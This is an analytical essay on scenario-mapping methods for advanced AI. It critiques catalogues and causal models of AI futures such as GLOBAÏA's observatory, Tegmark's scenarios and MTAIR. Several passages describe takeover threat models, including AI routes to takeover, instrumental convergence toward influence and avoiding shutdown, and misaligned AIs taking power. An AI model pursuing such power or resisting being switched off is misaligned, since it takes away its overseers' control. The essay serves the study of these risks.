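# Scenario-mapping projects for advanced AI: what they catalogue and how their scenarios are evaluated

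## What a scenario map is and what it can be judged on

Scenario mapping means laying out, side by side, several ways the future could go. Since about 2019, researchers, governments, charities and individuals have applied it to advanced AI, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive work. Some have written a single story with dated events, while others have built public websites or tables with millions of combinations. The techniques are much older and come from nuclear strategy, the oil business and, in one case, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology.

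### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, with no claim that it will. A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, and anyone can score it once the outcome is known. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, scored forecasts in tournaments where thousands of volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by members of one competing team, describes the scoring method, the Brier rule. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the error is the squared difference between that number and the forecast. A forecast of 80% therefore has an error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

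A scenario has no probability to enter into that sum. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, built much of its work on scenarios, and its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines them as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". If events take another course, no probability was wrong, because none was given. Depending on the authors, leaving out likelihoods is either an honest account of what they were doing or a convenient way to avoid being judged wrong.

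Not all practitioners separate scenarios from forecasts. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) report a division of scenarios into predictive (what will happen?), exploratory (what can happen?) and normative (how could we reach a given target?). A predictive scenario is a forecast. A normative scenario describes what its writers want, which readers can easily forget when it includes dates and a plot.

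Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 definitions from the planning literature and found more agreement among them than the field's complaints about confusion would suggest. By these definitions, scenarios are descriptions or stories about the future and forces outside the user's control. They should be plausible and consistent, and they come in sets whose members differ in some way that matters. The sample leans towards the school of planning that grew up around the oil company Shell, which helps explain why plausibility ranks high and probability is rarely mentioned.

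### From Kahn's stories to the four-box matrix

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank working for the US military, made scenarios a formal tool in the late 1950s, using them to describe the conditions under which a weapons system or strategy would have to perform. Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist known for writing about nuclear war, reportedly liked the term because it emphasized making up a story rather than forecasting. Pierre Wack brought the practice into business at Shell in the 1970s, and Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) made Shell's version the default.

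To build a two-axis matrix, a group lists the forces that could shape its future, picks the two that seem most important and most uncertain, and defines two extremes for each. Combining the extremes gives four boxes. For AI, the axes might be slow or fast progress and concentrated or widespread control. Each box is the starting point for a scenario, which someone then writes up as a story.

The matrix is quick and easy to remember, but two axes cannot capture much, and people can disagree about what the axes mean without noticing. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review by RAND researchers, describes a Dutch spatial-planning project in which observers found three contradictory readings of the same axes. The project went ahead anyway, and its publications treated the axes differently.

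A two-axis matrix produces a set of four scenarios. A set covers more than a single story, which follows only one path, but it is still a selection. A scenario map is meant to show the full range of possibilities from which that selection was made. One way to draw it is as a network, with scenarios as points and causal links as arrows. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), recommended this for AI, noting that one such technique typically handles 30 to 50 scenarios, while traditional methods handle two to eight. The other way is to list the features of the future that could vary and form every combination of them. Bishop and colleagues point out that the two-axis matrix is the smallest case of this.

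### General morphological analysis, step by step

Fritz Zwicky, a Caltech astrophysicist, developed the combinatorial method in the 1940s and used it on problems as different as jet engines and the law of space travel. Swedish defence researchers arrived at much the same idea in the early 1990s, before they learned of Zwicky's work. One of them, Tom Ritchey, describes this in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis* (2009). From 1995 on, his agency contributed software that made large cases workable.

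The method begins with a list of parameters, the features of the future that could turn out in several ways, and a list of values for each. Take a small AI example with three parameters:

- speed of progress: plateau, gradual or fast
- who holds the technology: one developer, several developers or anyone
- an international treaty: yes or no

The next step is to form every combination of one value from each parameter. The resulting 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations make up the scenario space.

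Then comes the cross-consistency assessment. Analysts take the values two at a time and ask whether the two could exist together. They do not ask whether one causes the other. Here there are 9 pairs of speed and holder, 6 of speed and treaty, and 6 of holder and treaty, so 21 questions in all. Suppose the analysts reject two pairs. A plateau does not fit with a single developer, they argue, because rivals would have time to catch up. Fast progress does not fit with the technology being in anyone's hands, because public copies would lag far behind the leader. Each rejected pair takes out two combinations, one with a treaty and one without, which leaves 14:

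| | One developer | Several developers | Anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradual | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both rejections can be challenged, and reversing either would change the map. A government could protect a monopoly through a plateau, and a leading developer could publish its best model.

The analysts can now filter the remaining combinations. If they fix "anyone" as the holder, four are left, none of them with fast progress. They pick a few of the remaining combinations to write up as stories.

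Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives the general formulas. With n parameters that have v₁, v₂, …, vₙ values:

- number of combinations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ
- number of pairs to judge = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two different parameters i and j

If each of n parameters has v values, there are vⁿ combinations and ½n(n − 1)v² pairs of values from different parameters. The method depends on the number of combinations growing exponentially with n while the number of pairs grows only with the square of n. With four values each, five parameters give 1,024 combinations and 160 pairs. Nine parameters give 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs, which a patient group can work through.

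The research group Convergence Analysis, which has argued for scenario planning on the ground that neither AI experts nor forecasters predict AI reliably, describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield. The study had five parameters and 486 combinations, too many to reason through by hand, so Hua and Belfield took the shortcut of considering the parameters one at a time. This misses interactions between parameters. For example, someone who would prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, other things equal, might prefer the earlier date if making AI safe turned out to be easy. Judging pairs of parameter values for the same study would have taken 126 questions. Later projects have run the full procedure on as few as 512 combinations, in a policy exercise, and as many as many millions, in a survey of AI risk.

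Checking pairs can't catch every impossible combination, though, because three values can be impossible together even when any two of them fit. In the example, a treaty might be workable with one developer and fast progress, or with several developers and gradual progress, but not with several developers and fast progress.

The grounds for rejecting a pair matter as much as the number of pairs rejected. Ritchey distinguishes three. Some pairs are logically contradictory. For example, a Swedish shelter programme could not both build only in the largest cities and give everyone the same quality of shelter. Others conflict with what we know of the world, as any plan to prevent earthquakes would. Others are merely undesirable, such as supplying a fire service with specialised equipment but no training to use it. Rejecting undesirable pairs makes sense in a model of good policy, but a map of what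 could happen that leaves out futures because they would be unwise or wrong may omit cases that planners need to see.

For AI, the rejections that need the most care are those based on present knowledge. Ritchey (2022) writes in *General Morphological Analysis* that the assessment can shrink a typical field by 90% or even 99%, but that models of the long-term future often shrink far less, because it is hard to be confident that something will stay impossible. The toy example keeps 14 of its 18 combinations, or 78%. If a map of AI futures rejects nearly every combination, readers should look for the written reason behind each rejected pair. One common mistake is to treat an indirect link as a direct one. If two parameters constrain each other only through a third, ruling out pairs of their values constrains the model twice and removes futures that were possible.

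### Why detail makes a story less likely

A combination of three values is an outline. Turning it into a story means adding events, and each added event usually makes the whole less probable. This follows from what Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the conjunction rule, which is that the probability of A and B both happening cannot exceed the probability of either alone. The probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of each step given the steps before it. Ten steps at 80% each come to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and ten steps at 90% come to about 35%.

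The 11% figure assumes that each step is 80% likely given the steps before it. If ten events are each 80% likely on their own but tend to happen together, the chance that all ten happen can be far higher than 11%. The 11% is also the probability of that exact sequence, and other paths may lead to the same ending. Most people who write detailed scenarios mean that something like this could happen, which is reasonable as long as the reader can tell which details are essential and which are incidental.

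Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail, though added detail cannot make it more probable. In an experiment from the early 1980s, one group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A separate group judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave a higher figure. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that because the groups were separate, nobody in the first could have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, and people seem to judge how coherent the story is. Tversky and Kahneman observed that a conjunction can look more representative than one of its parts.

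Writing several scenarios instead of one does not solve this problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine various routes to the break-up of Canada. Before the exercise, their probabilities summed to about 100%, as they must. *Mind Wide Open* reports that afterwards the average expert's total was 158%. Picturing each possibility in detail had led the experts to raise its probability without lowering any other.

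### Five standards

A map can do well by one standard and badly by another, so praise or criticism means little until it names the standard.

Internal consistency is the easiest criterion to check because it requires no knowledge of the future. A scenario fails if two of its parts cannot both be true, such as when a single developer controls the technology and anyone can download it. However, critics cited by the European Environment Agency argue that the two-axis method tends to discard surprising developments as inconsistent or illogical, when the inconsistency may lie in the planners' assumptions.

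Coverage fails when something that could happen has no place on the map. An addendum to a 1999 US commission report reviewed 20 national security scenario studies and found that all of them mostly extrapolated current worries. Combining the possibilities on a list cannot restore one that was left off. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) applied morphological analysis to the next thousand years to help astronomers imagine what technology on other planets might look like from afar. They arrived at ten futures, made no claim about how likely any of them was, and stated that they had left out human extinction. That omission was acceptable for their purpose but would disqualify a map of AI risk.

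Plausibility is the judgement that a scenario could happen, which is a weaker claim than a probability. A scenario fails this test if informed people who have heard the reasoning still cannot see how it would come about. But informed people can all be wrong. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners in the mid-2000s wrote scenarios that allowed for commercial spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought private human spaceflight unrealistic and rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, but private companies now fly astronauts to orbit.

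A scenario can be judged for accuracy only if it contains something checkable, such as a date, a quantity or a named development, and it fails if those turn out false. A single detailed story can fail this test, but a complete map will always contain some combination that matches what happens, so a match is not evidence of forecasting skill.

A scenario is not useful for decisions if the people it was meant for would have done the same without it. The rejected NASA scenarios were arguably useful, because the centre later moved towards a role that one of them had described, as a partner to commercial and international programmes. In a study of 24 large Australian companies, also in the overview by Chermack and colleagues, many treated climate scenarios as a formality, and only some showed concrete changes in investment or risk management. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 evaluative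 studies and found little compelling evidence for the benefits that advocates claim. Only one of the studies measured the effect on organisational performance. It linked scenario use to higher profits in two British industries, but that correlation could equally mean that well-run firms plan more. None had gone back to test thoroughly whether organisations that used scenarios ended up with more robust strategies.

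## Public observatories and online catalogues of AI futures

Visitors to a website that catalogues AI futures can rely only on the entries and their arrangement, whereas people who use a company's scenarios have often helped to write them. Some catalogues are a single blog post. Others, known as observatories, put scenarios beside charts of measured progress and aim to keep both up to date.

### GLOBAÏA's observatory

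GLOBAÏA, a non-profit that turns scientific data into visualizations for the public, runs the Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory. The full version, *Faster Than Oversight*, takes more than an hour to read and covers test scores and training costs, then harms and regulation, then possible futures. GLOBAÏA does not claim to be neutral on whether AI risk deserves serious public attention, and it asks readers not to cite the site as a primary research source.

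Most of the charts show other people's measurements. One uses data from METR, an organisation that tests how long AI systems can work unaided. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which AI agents succeed half the time. That length was 2 seconds in 2019 and about 17 hours in April 2026, though METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks, and GLOBAÏA repeats the warning. Other data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and benchmark scores, from Stanford University's AI Index and from company filings.

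The front page dates the last update to 1 December 2026. According to GLOBAÏA, the METR series and an index of model capabilities refresh automatically each month, while its staff revise most other charts from time to time. Some parts are well out of date. The full version lists 27% as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2% for a model that could use tools. The site is also inconsistent on funding. The front page lists spending on AI capabilities as 700 to 1,400 times spending on AI safety, but the full version lists it as 200 to 1,200 times.

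GLOBAÏA's *53 Ways This Could Go Wrong* sorts 53 failure modes, or ways in which AI systems and their use can cause harm, into eight categories. It grades the evidence for each at one of three levels:

- Demonstrated: seen in deployed systems or experiments
- Observed: evident in research settings or early deployment
- Projected: grounded in theory but not yet confirmed

The first two grades overlap, since most experiments take place in research settings. The boundary with "projected" is clearer and matters most to readers, because it separates what has happened from what someone expects. None of the grades covers how often a failure occurs or how much damage it does.

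The site also lists real incidents, 148 according to GLOBAÏA's *The Risks*. GLOBAÏA picks at most one example per year for each of 53 failure modes, so a year's total shows how many kinds of failure had an example. GLOBAÏA describes the incidents as rising sharply after 2022. They may well be, but a list built this way is a poor measure of that. By comparison, the OECD's public incident monitor has more than 14,000 entries.

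### Where the scenarios come from

The scenarios are on a separate page, GLOBAÏA's *How It Could Go*, which shows 26 outcomes as dots, from "egalitarian utopia" to "cosmic coalition". The further right a dot is, the more control humans keep, and the higher it is, the better they fare. Clicking on a dot brings up a short narrative and an older story it resembles. Visitors can also overlay eight routes to an AI takeover. A second display arranges 17 scenarios for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

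These dots look much like the test results plotted on the METR chart, but they represent an editor's judgement. In its notes, GLOBAÏA calls the scenarios its own synthesis of the expert literature, compiled from thought experiments, academic papers and "expert speculation", and says they are not predictions or forecasts. The three works it lists as scenario sources are by the AI researchers Eric Drexler and Paul Christiano and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. GLOBAÏA does not explain in the notes how it searched the literature or when it treated two similar stories as separate scenarios. Nor does it give a scale for either axis or identify who placed the dots.

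The name "egalitarian utopia" seems to come from a source outside those three. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used it for one of twelve scenarios in his popular book *Life 3.0* (2017), which GLOBAÏA lists among its general reading. He took the idea from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003). In that society, robots use free designs to build whatever anyone asks for, nobody owns property, and there is no superintelligent AI.

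Tegmark wanted readers to say what future they want, and he thinks it a mistake to ask passively what will happen. He introduces the twelve scenarios as a range to rank from best to worst, and says the list is incomplete but chosen to span the possibilities. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from 14,866 people to an online poll that accompanied the book, including which scenario they preferred. Because the list is meant to draw out preferences, it can include futures that Tegmark thinks unlikely. For example, he includes a section on why his "libertarian utopia", in which humans and superintelligent machines coexist under property rights, may never happen. He questions why the machines would respect the property of people they don't need.

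Later accounts of the list left out those doubts. They were already missing from the book's table, which sums up each scenario in a sentence or two. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, republished those summaries on their own for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tegmark co-founded. In May 2026, Blaze Media's *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026) reported that MIT had identified 12 possible outcomes of AI, including the libertarian and egalitarian utopias, although the list came from a chapter by one professor and was partly borrowed from a novel.

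Tegmark's scenarios also show how much a dot's position can depend on who places it. In the one he calls "1984", a human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. Humans are in control, but only a few of them, so the dot could go near either end of GLOBAÏA's horizontal axis. In "benevolent dictator", an AI ends poverty and disease, watches everyone and punishes anyone who tries to build a rival. Most people are content, though some find their lives pointless. That dot would sit high if wellbeing meant comfort and lower if it included freedom. GLOBAÏA could make placement less dependent on individual judgment by publishing a scale for each axis, having several people place the dots independently and reporting how far they agreed.

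The takeoff display has a similar weakness. Its 17 scenarios run from a transition lasting decades to a leap within days, an order GLOBAÏA also describes as safest to most dangerous. A faster takeoff may well be more dangerous, since it would leave less time to correct mistakes, but the display assumes this and so cannot be evidence for it. GLOBAÏA also defines takeoff in two ways, as the step from narrow AI to general intelligence and as the step from human level to superintelligence. A person could reasonably expect the first to take decades and the second to take days.

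### Counting entries

According to GLOBAÏA, the clustering on its map reveals that "most scenarios involve surrendering control." This may be a fair description of the catalogue, but many readers will take it as a claim about the future, which counting entries cannot support.

Suppose a catalogue has ten entries, and humans surrender control in four of them. An editor then splits each of the four in two, according to whether the AI is conscious. The catalogue now has fourteen entries, and eight of them, or 57%, involve surrendering control. Nobody has learned anything about AI. The probability of each old entry A has simply divided between its two halves:

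P(A) = P(A and the AI is conscious) + P(A and the AI is not conscious)

The share of entries that describe an outcome equals the probability of that outcome only if every entry is equally likely and no two can happen together, and nobody compiling these lists has tried to meet those conditions.

*60+ Possible Futures*, a list on a discussion forum that readers helped to extend, splits one scenario into two entries. In the first, an AGI turns everyone into paperclips, and neither the AGI nor the paperclips are conscious. The second is the same except that the AGI is conscious and can enjoy the paperclips. AGI wipes out humanity in eight of the list's 73 entries, or 11%. Merging the two paperclip entries would make it seven of 72, just under 10%.

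To avoid needless splitting, the compiler required that a reader's suggestion not overlap substantially with existing entries. The compiler also had to give it at least a 0.01% chance of happening. If all 73 entries just met this very low threshold and no two could both happen, their probabilities would total only 0.73%, leaving almost all the probability unassigned. The compiler presents the list only as a brainstorm.

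The compiler also asks readers how much probability they would put on each future, which works only if the futures exclude one another, and many don't. One commenter judged it "close to 100% certain" that everyone would have a superintelligent personal assistant and called four other entries borderline certain, including brain implants that make people more intelligent. Those ratings make sense only if several entries can come true together. Another commenter suspected the real future would be a mixture of the stereotypes on the list.

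GLOBAÏA's count of 34 plausible futures is also flawed because it adds eight takeover routes to the 26 outcomes, although a route leads to an outcome and is not an alternative to one. Every takeover involves a loss of control. If exactly half of the 26 outcomes did too, including the routes would raise the share of futures with a loss of control from 13 of 26 (50%) to 21 of 34 (62%).

Tegmark chose his twelve scenarios for their variety, and in six of them an AI has final control. Libertarian utopia would be a seventh if one counts a world where superintelligent machines own most of the computing power and cannot be challenged. Whether most of the scenarios involve surrendering control therefore depends on how one classifies that scenario.

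GLOBAÏA also concludes from the map that the bad outcomes are the ones nobody can reverse, but the map has no axis for reversibility. In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, most people are happy even though they could not remove the AI that rules them.

Counting the entries in a catalogue can show what people have written about, provided the collectors explain where they looked. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks, which its researchers extracted from 74 existing frameworks. Many people have listed the risks that have many entries, but those risks are not necessarily serious. The group studied severity separately by surveying 272 experts for *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

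Editors with a different outlook would produce a different count. The *Technology Future Index*, an interactive dashboard, is a reply to what its maker calls "doomer stories". Users choose one of four futures, such as Open Frontiers or Wild West, and move sliders to see how the projected figures change. The proportion of gloomy entries in the index would be no more useful for predicting the future than the proportion at GLOBAÏA.

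### Turning a risk by 2100 into a yearly risk

GLOBAÏA shows probabilities in a panel of expert estimates, separate from the map. Two of them come from a 2022 forecasting tournament and estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. GLOBAÏA converts both figures into yearly risks to compare them with safety limits for other technologies.

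Let P be the chance of disaster by 2100 and p the chance in any one year. Avoiding disaster until 2100 means avoiding it 75 years in a row, so

1 − P = (1 − p)⁷⁵

and therefore p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/75).

For the superforecasters, 1 − P is 0.9962. Its 75th root is about 0.999949, so the yearly risk is 0.0051%, or 1 in 19,700. For the experts, the 75th root of 0.97 is about 0.999594, so the yearly risk is 0.041%, or 1 in 2,460. GLOBAÏA rounds these to 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,500 and compares them with 1 in 10,000, which it gives as the tolerated yearly risk for an existing dam. The superforecasters' figure is about half that limit, and the experts' is about four times it. By the same formula, a dam exactly at the limit has a 0.75% chance of failing within 75 years.

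The arithmetic is correct, and the conversion is useful because it puts the numbers on the same timescale. A reader could easily misjudge how 0.38% compares with 1 in 10,000.

But the formula assumes the same risk every year, and the forecasters gave only a total. If the danger is greatest in the years when AI first outperforms people, the average understates the risk in those years and overstates it in others. If the experts' whole 3% fell within a single decade, the risk would be about 1 in 330 in each of those ten years, 30 times the dam limit, and zero in the other 65.

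The conversion does not make the forecasts more reliable. Someone who thinks 3% is ten times too high will think the same of 1 in 2,460. Engineers can check their methods against past dam failures, but there are no past human extinctions to check these forecasts against. The comparison does show that, if the experts are roughly right, the yearly risk from AI is higher than regulators accept for one dam, and the harm would be incomparably greater, as GLOBAÏA points out. Even the superforecasters' figure would then look high, because a sensible limit for extinction risk would be far stricter than one for a local flood.

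GLOBAÏA does not convert the best-known figure in its panel, the median AI researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, because the formula needs a number of years and the survey set no date.

### Question trees

Other sites show visitors a scenario based on their answers to a series of questions. The *Singularity Possibilities Map* has about 20 questions on AI capability, alignment (whether AI systems pursue what people intend), governance and power. The answers lead to one of 28 outcomes, and the visitor then gets a timeline of how that future unfolds and a vignette of how its events would affect someone in their profession. The outcomes are grouped into 13 families. "The Plateau" has four versions and "The Capture" has one because the makers divided some ideas more finely than others.

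The questions make visitors think about causes, which a map of dots doesn't require. But they lead to a single story that seems to follow from the visitor's beliefs, as if each belief were certain. Someone who is 90% sure of each of 20 independent answers should be only 12% sure that all 20 are right, and the story's personal detail can make that easy to forget.

A smaller tree has the advantage that readers can see it all at once. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026), a blog post of 12 November, uses six questions to reach ten endings. The first question is whether we build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is massively better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

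| Ending | How the tree gets there |
|---|---|
| Misuse Doom | straight from the present |
| Butlerian Jihad (a ban on superintelligence) | straight from the present |
| Enduring Complementarity | no ASI, most jobs remain |
| Permanent Underclass | no ASI, almost all jobs automated |
| Classic Doom | ASI, not aligned, fatal |
| Orion's Arm | ASI, not aligned, survivable |
| The Singleton | ASI, aligned to a system of values |
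| The World State | one ASI, obeys its operator |
| Power Concentration | a few ASIs, obey their operators |
| MAD World | many ASIs, obey their operators |

Readers can estimate how likely an ending is by putting their own probabilities on the branches that lead to it and multiplying them. If we ignore the two endings that come straight from the present, someone who gives ASI a 50% chance, failed alignment a 50% chance if ASI arrives, and a fatal result a 40% chance if alignment fails would give Classic Doom a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%. Splitting another ending in two would not change that figure, so a tree used this way avoids the counting error.

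The drawback of the tree is that the order of its questions determines which combinations of answers it includes. Borretti asks how many ASIs there are only when they obey their operators. An ASI aligned to a system of values leads directly to a single ruling mind, because Borretti expects it to start by preventing anyone from building a rival. In morphological analysis, this would be excluding a pair of parameter values for a stated reason. A reader who finds the reason weak has nowhere on the tree to put a world with several such ASIs. Borretti also allows that the ban on superintelligence could fail and return the world to the start of the tree, so the ban is not really an ending.

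### FutureScapes and its three measures

DARI, an organisation that wants to prepare humanity for living with superintelligent AI, has proposed a much larger catalogue called *FutureScapes*. In March 2026 the project's page called it a "living public atlas" but described most of its parts in the future tense. Each scenario was to have a profile covering its claims, its supporters, the arguments for and against it, and what it would mean for work, government and human survival. DARI also planned a quiz, a way of tracking new variants, and a dashboard showing separately how much public attention each scenario gets, how plausible experts find it and what markets imply about it.

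Catalogues of AI futures do well to separate public attention, expert opinion and market forecasts. A successful film could draw enormous attention to a scenario without changing any expert's mind, and markets are bad at forecasting extinction because nobody would be left to collect on a winning bet. Showing all three could also make clear that the number of times a story has been told is a measure of public attention.

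FutureScapes does not appear to exist yet. A web search for its name found only DARI's own pages and no working atlas, though one search could have missed it. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, has already published a more modest project called AI Pathways. It consists of two detailed scenarios with related questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where people can estimate the probability of some of the developments and later check how accurate their forecasts were.

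## Ontologies and causal maps of the paths to advanced AI

An ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. In an ontology of AI futures, the things are causes, events and outcomes, and some projects add the claims that people argue about. The ontology can record that one outcome might bring about another, whereas a list of outcomes can include both "AI takes most jobs" and "people lose control of their institutions" without connecting them. Drawing the things as boxes and the relations as arrows turns the ontology into a map of paths.

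Someone who changes their mind about one box in a causal map can follow the arrows to see which outcomes have become more likely. Two people who disagree about an outcome can work backwards to find the box that is the source of their disagreement.

### Classifying risks and connecting them

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from existing frameworks, sorts its entries by cause and into seven domains, such as misinformation. The causal labels record whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it happens before or after the system is deployed. The labels describe each risk separately and don't link it to other risks.

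In one scenario, AI becomes good at most work, companies replace their staff, and people without wages lose their say in how society runs. The Repository covers the decline in jobs under socioeconomic harms and the loss of autonomy under human-computer interaction. Both could be labelled "unintentional" and "after deployment". A researcher can use these entries to find out in minutes which frameworks discuss job losses. They don't help a government work out whether income support would protect people's autonomy, because that depends on the causal link between the two entries, which the Repository doesn't record.

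The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also asked experts which groups should deal with AI risks and which are most exposed to them. The experts gave the main responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI, and judged users and the public most vulnerable. A map of paths to advanced AI could show which steps each of these groups can change.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, both classifies and connects. The classification has seven dimensions:

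- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing at something
- whether humans or AIs act
- whether one agent is involved or several
- whether the causes form a straight line or interact through feedback
- whether outsiders suffer
- whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one

Chin then draws a path for each of six risks, from a hazard through an event to a consequence.

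| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | A model with the relevant skills | Release of an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | A model with hacking skills | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction |
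| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-hungry data centres | More use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | Unstable international relations | Almost any trigger | War |

The paths show where someone could intervene. Against a biological attack, a government could restrict the AI tool that helps design the pathogen, or it could prepare for a pandemic. There are far fewer ways to intervene early in a gradual loss of control, because people want AI with general abilities. Chin concludes that most interventions there have to come later, by shaping how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

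The classification is less convincing. Chin labels the reach of a biological attack "internalized", defined as harm mostly confined to those directly involved, but most victims of a released pathogen would be bystanders. The summary table also lists gradual loss of control as "competent" and "first-order", but the section on that risk lists both dimensions as "variable". Chin acknowledges that each risk has only one path and that no path has a probability. The path for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction.

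### MTAIR's map of an argument

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to put most of the debate about catastrophic AI risk on a single map that could include probabilities. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) was a forerunner. MTAIR grew directly out of a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, which showed the main cruxes of the debate, meaning the disagreements that would change people's conclusions if settled.

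Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the effort to expand the diagram and turn it into software. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year. The team presented a preliminary version in Manheim's forum series *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) and a fuller account in the summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

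Most boxes on the map are variables, which can be disputed claims, such as whether AI will pursue goals of its own, or quantities, such as the rate of hardware progress. Other boxes are modules, which open to show a smaller map. Small squares marked AND, OR or NOT combine the answers from several boxes.

In MTAIR, an arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change your estimate of B, even if A doesn't cause B. For example, one module collects analogies with human evolution and other precedents, and it feeds into the estimates of how fast AI will improve. Human evolution doesn't affect the speed of AI progress, but it may be evidence of how abruptly intelligence can grow. Many of the map's links are causal, but because others aren't, a policymaker can't assume that acting on one box will change the boxes after it.

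The modules on the left of the map cover hardware, neuroscience, progress in AI, the race between developers, and the analogies. They feed a middle layer about how AGI (which MTAIR calls "high-level machine intelligence") might arrive, how fast takeoff would be, and whether training could produce a system with its own goals. Other modules cover safety research and whether each line of work would succeed.

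All this leads to two catastrophic outcomes. In one, a single AGI or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to overcome any opposition, and uses it in a way that ends humanity or ruins its prospects for good. The other, "loss of control", covers disasters in which nobody gains such an advantage, and it contains three variants:

- Many AIs pursue poor substitutes for what people want, and society goes irreversibly off course.
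- Many misaligned AIs seek influence and together take power from humans.
- AIs do what their users want, but competition between the users destroys most of what they value.

The last of these can happen without any technical failure. A breakthrough in alignment would make the other two endings less likely, but it would leave this one as likely as before, or even make it more likely by removing the alternatives. A catalogue could list all three endings without showing how such a breakthrough affects each one.

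### From a disputed premise to a catastrophe

One disputed premise on the map is that AGI will behave like an agent, planning and acting to achieve goals. Some researchers expect something closer to a set of tools. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent is more likely to seek influence, because resources and the ability to avoid being switched off help with almost any goal. An influence-seeking AGI that could gain a decisive advantage would try to do so. MTAIR assumes that a catastrophe would follow if the AGI succeeded and its goals conflicted with humanity's.

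The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose AGI exists, and:

- an agent-like AGI seeks influence with a probability of 70%, and any other kind with 10%
- the leading project is able to gain a decisive advantage with a probability of 40%
- that project's AGI is misaligned with a probability of 30%

Someone who gives the premise 80% gets a 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58% chance of influence-seeking, and so a 0.58 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 7.0% chance of catastrophe. Someone who gives it 20% gets a 22% chance of influence-seeking and a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. Their large disagreement about agents changes the result by less than a factor of three. If they agreed about agents but put misalignment at 30% and 3%, their results would differ tenfold, so with numbers like these it would be more useful for them to debate alignment.

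The chain follows only one route. MTAIR also allows for an AGI that faithfully obeys its operators when the operators want to take over.

The example also treats the steps as unrelated, but on MTAIR's map the premise about agents affects more than one of them. An agent-like AGI is more likely to improve itself or design a successor. That could make takeoff faster, and a faster takeoff would make a decisive advantage easier to gain. Suppose the premise has a probability of 50%, and the leading project can gain the advantage with a probability of 60% if AGI is agent-like and 20% if not. The average chance of influence-seeking is then 40%, and so is the average chance of being able to gain the advantage. Multiplying the averages gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 4.8%. Working through the two cases separately gives

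0.3 × (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 6.6%.

Ignoring the shared cause understates the risk by more than a quarter. When alternative routes lead to the same outcome, ignoring what they share can overstate the risk instead. If two unrelated failures each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If they are really the same failure under two names, the chance is only 20%.

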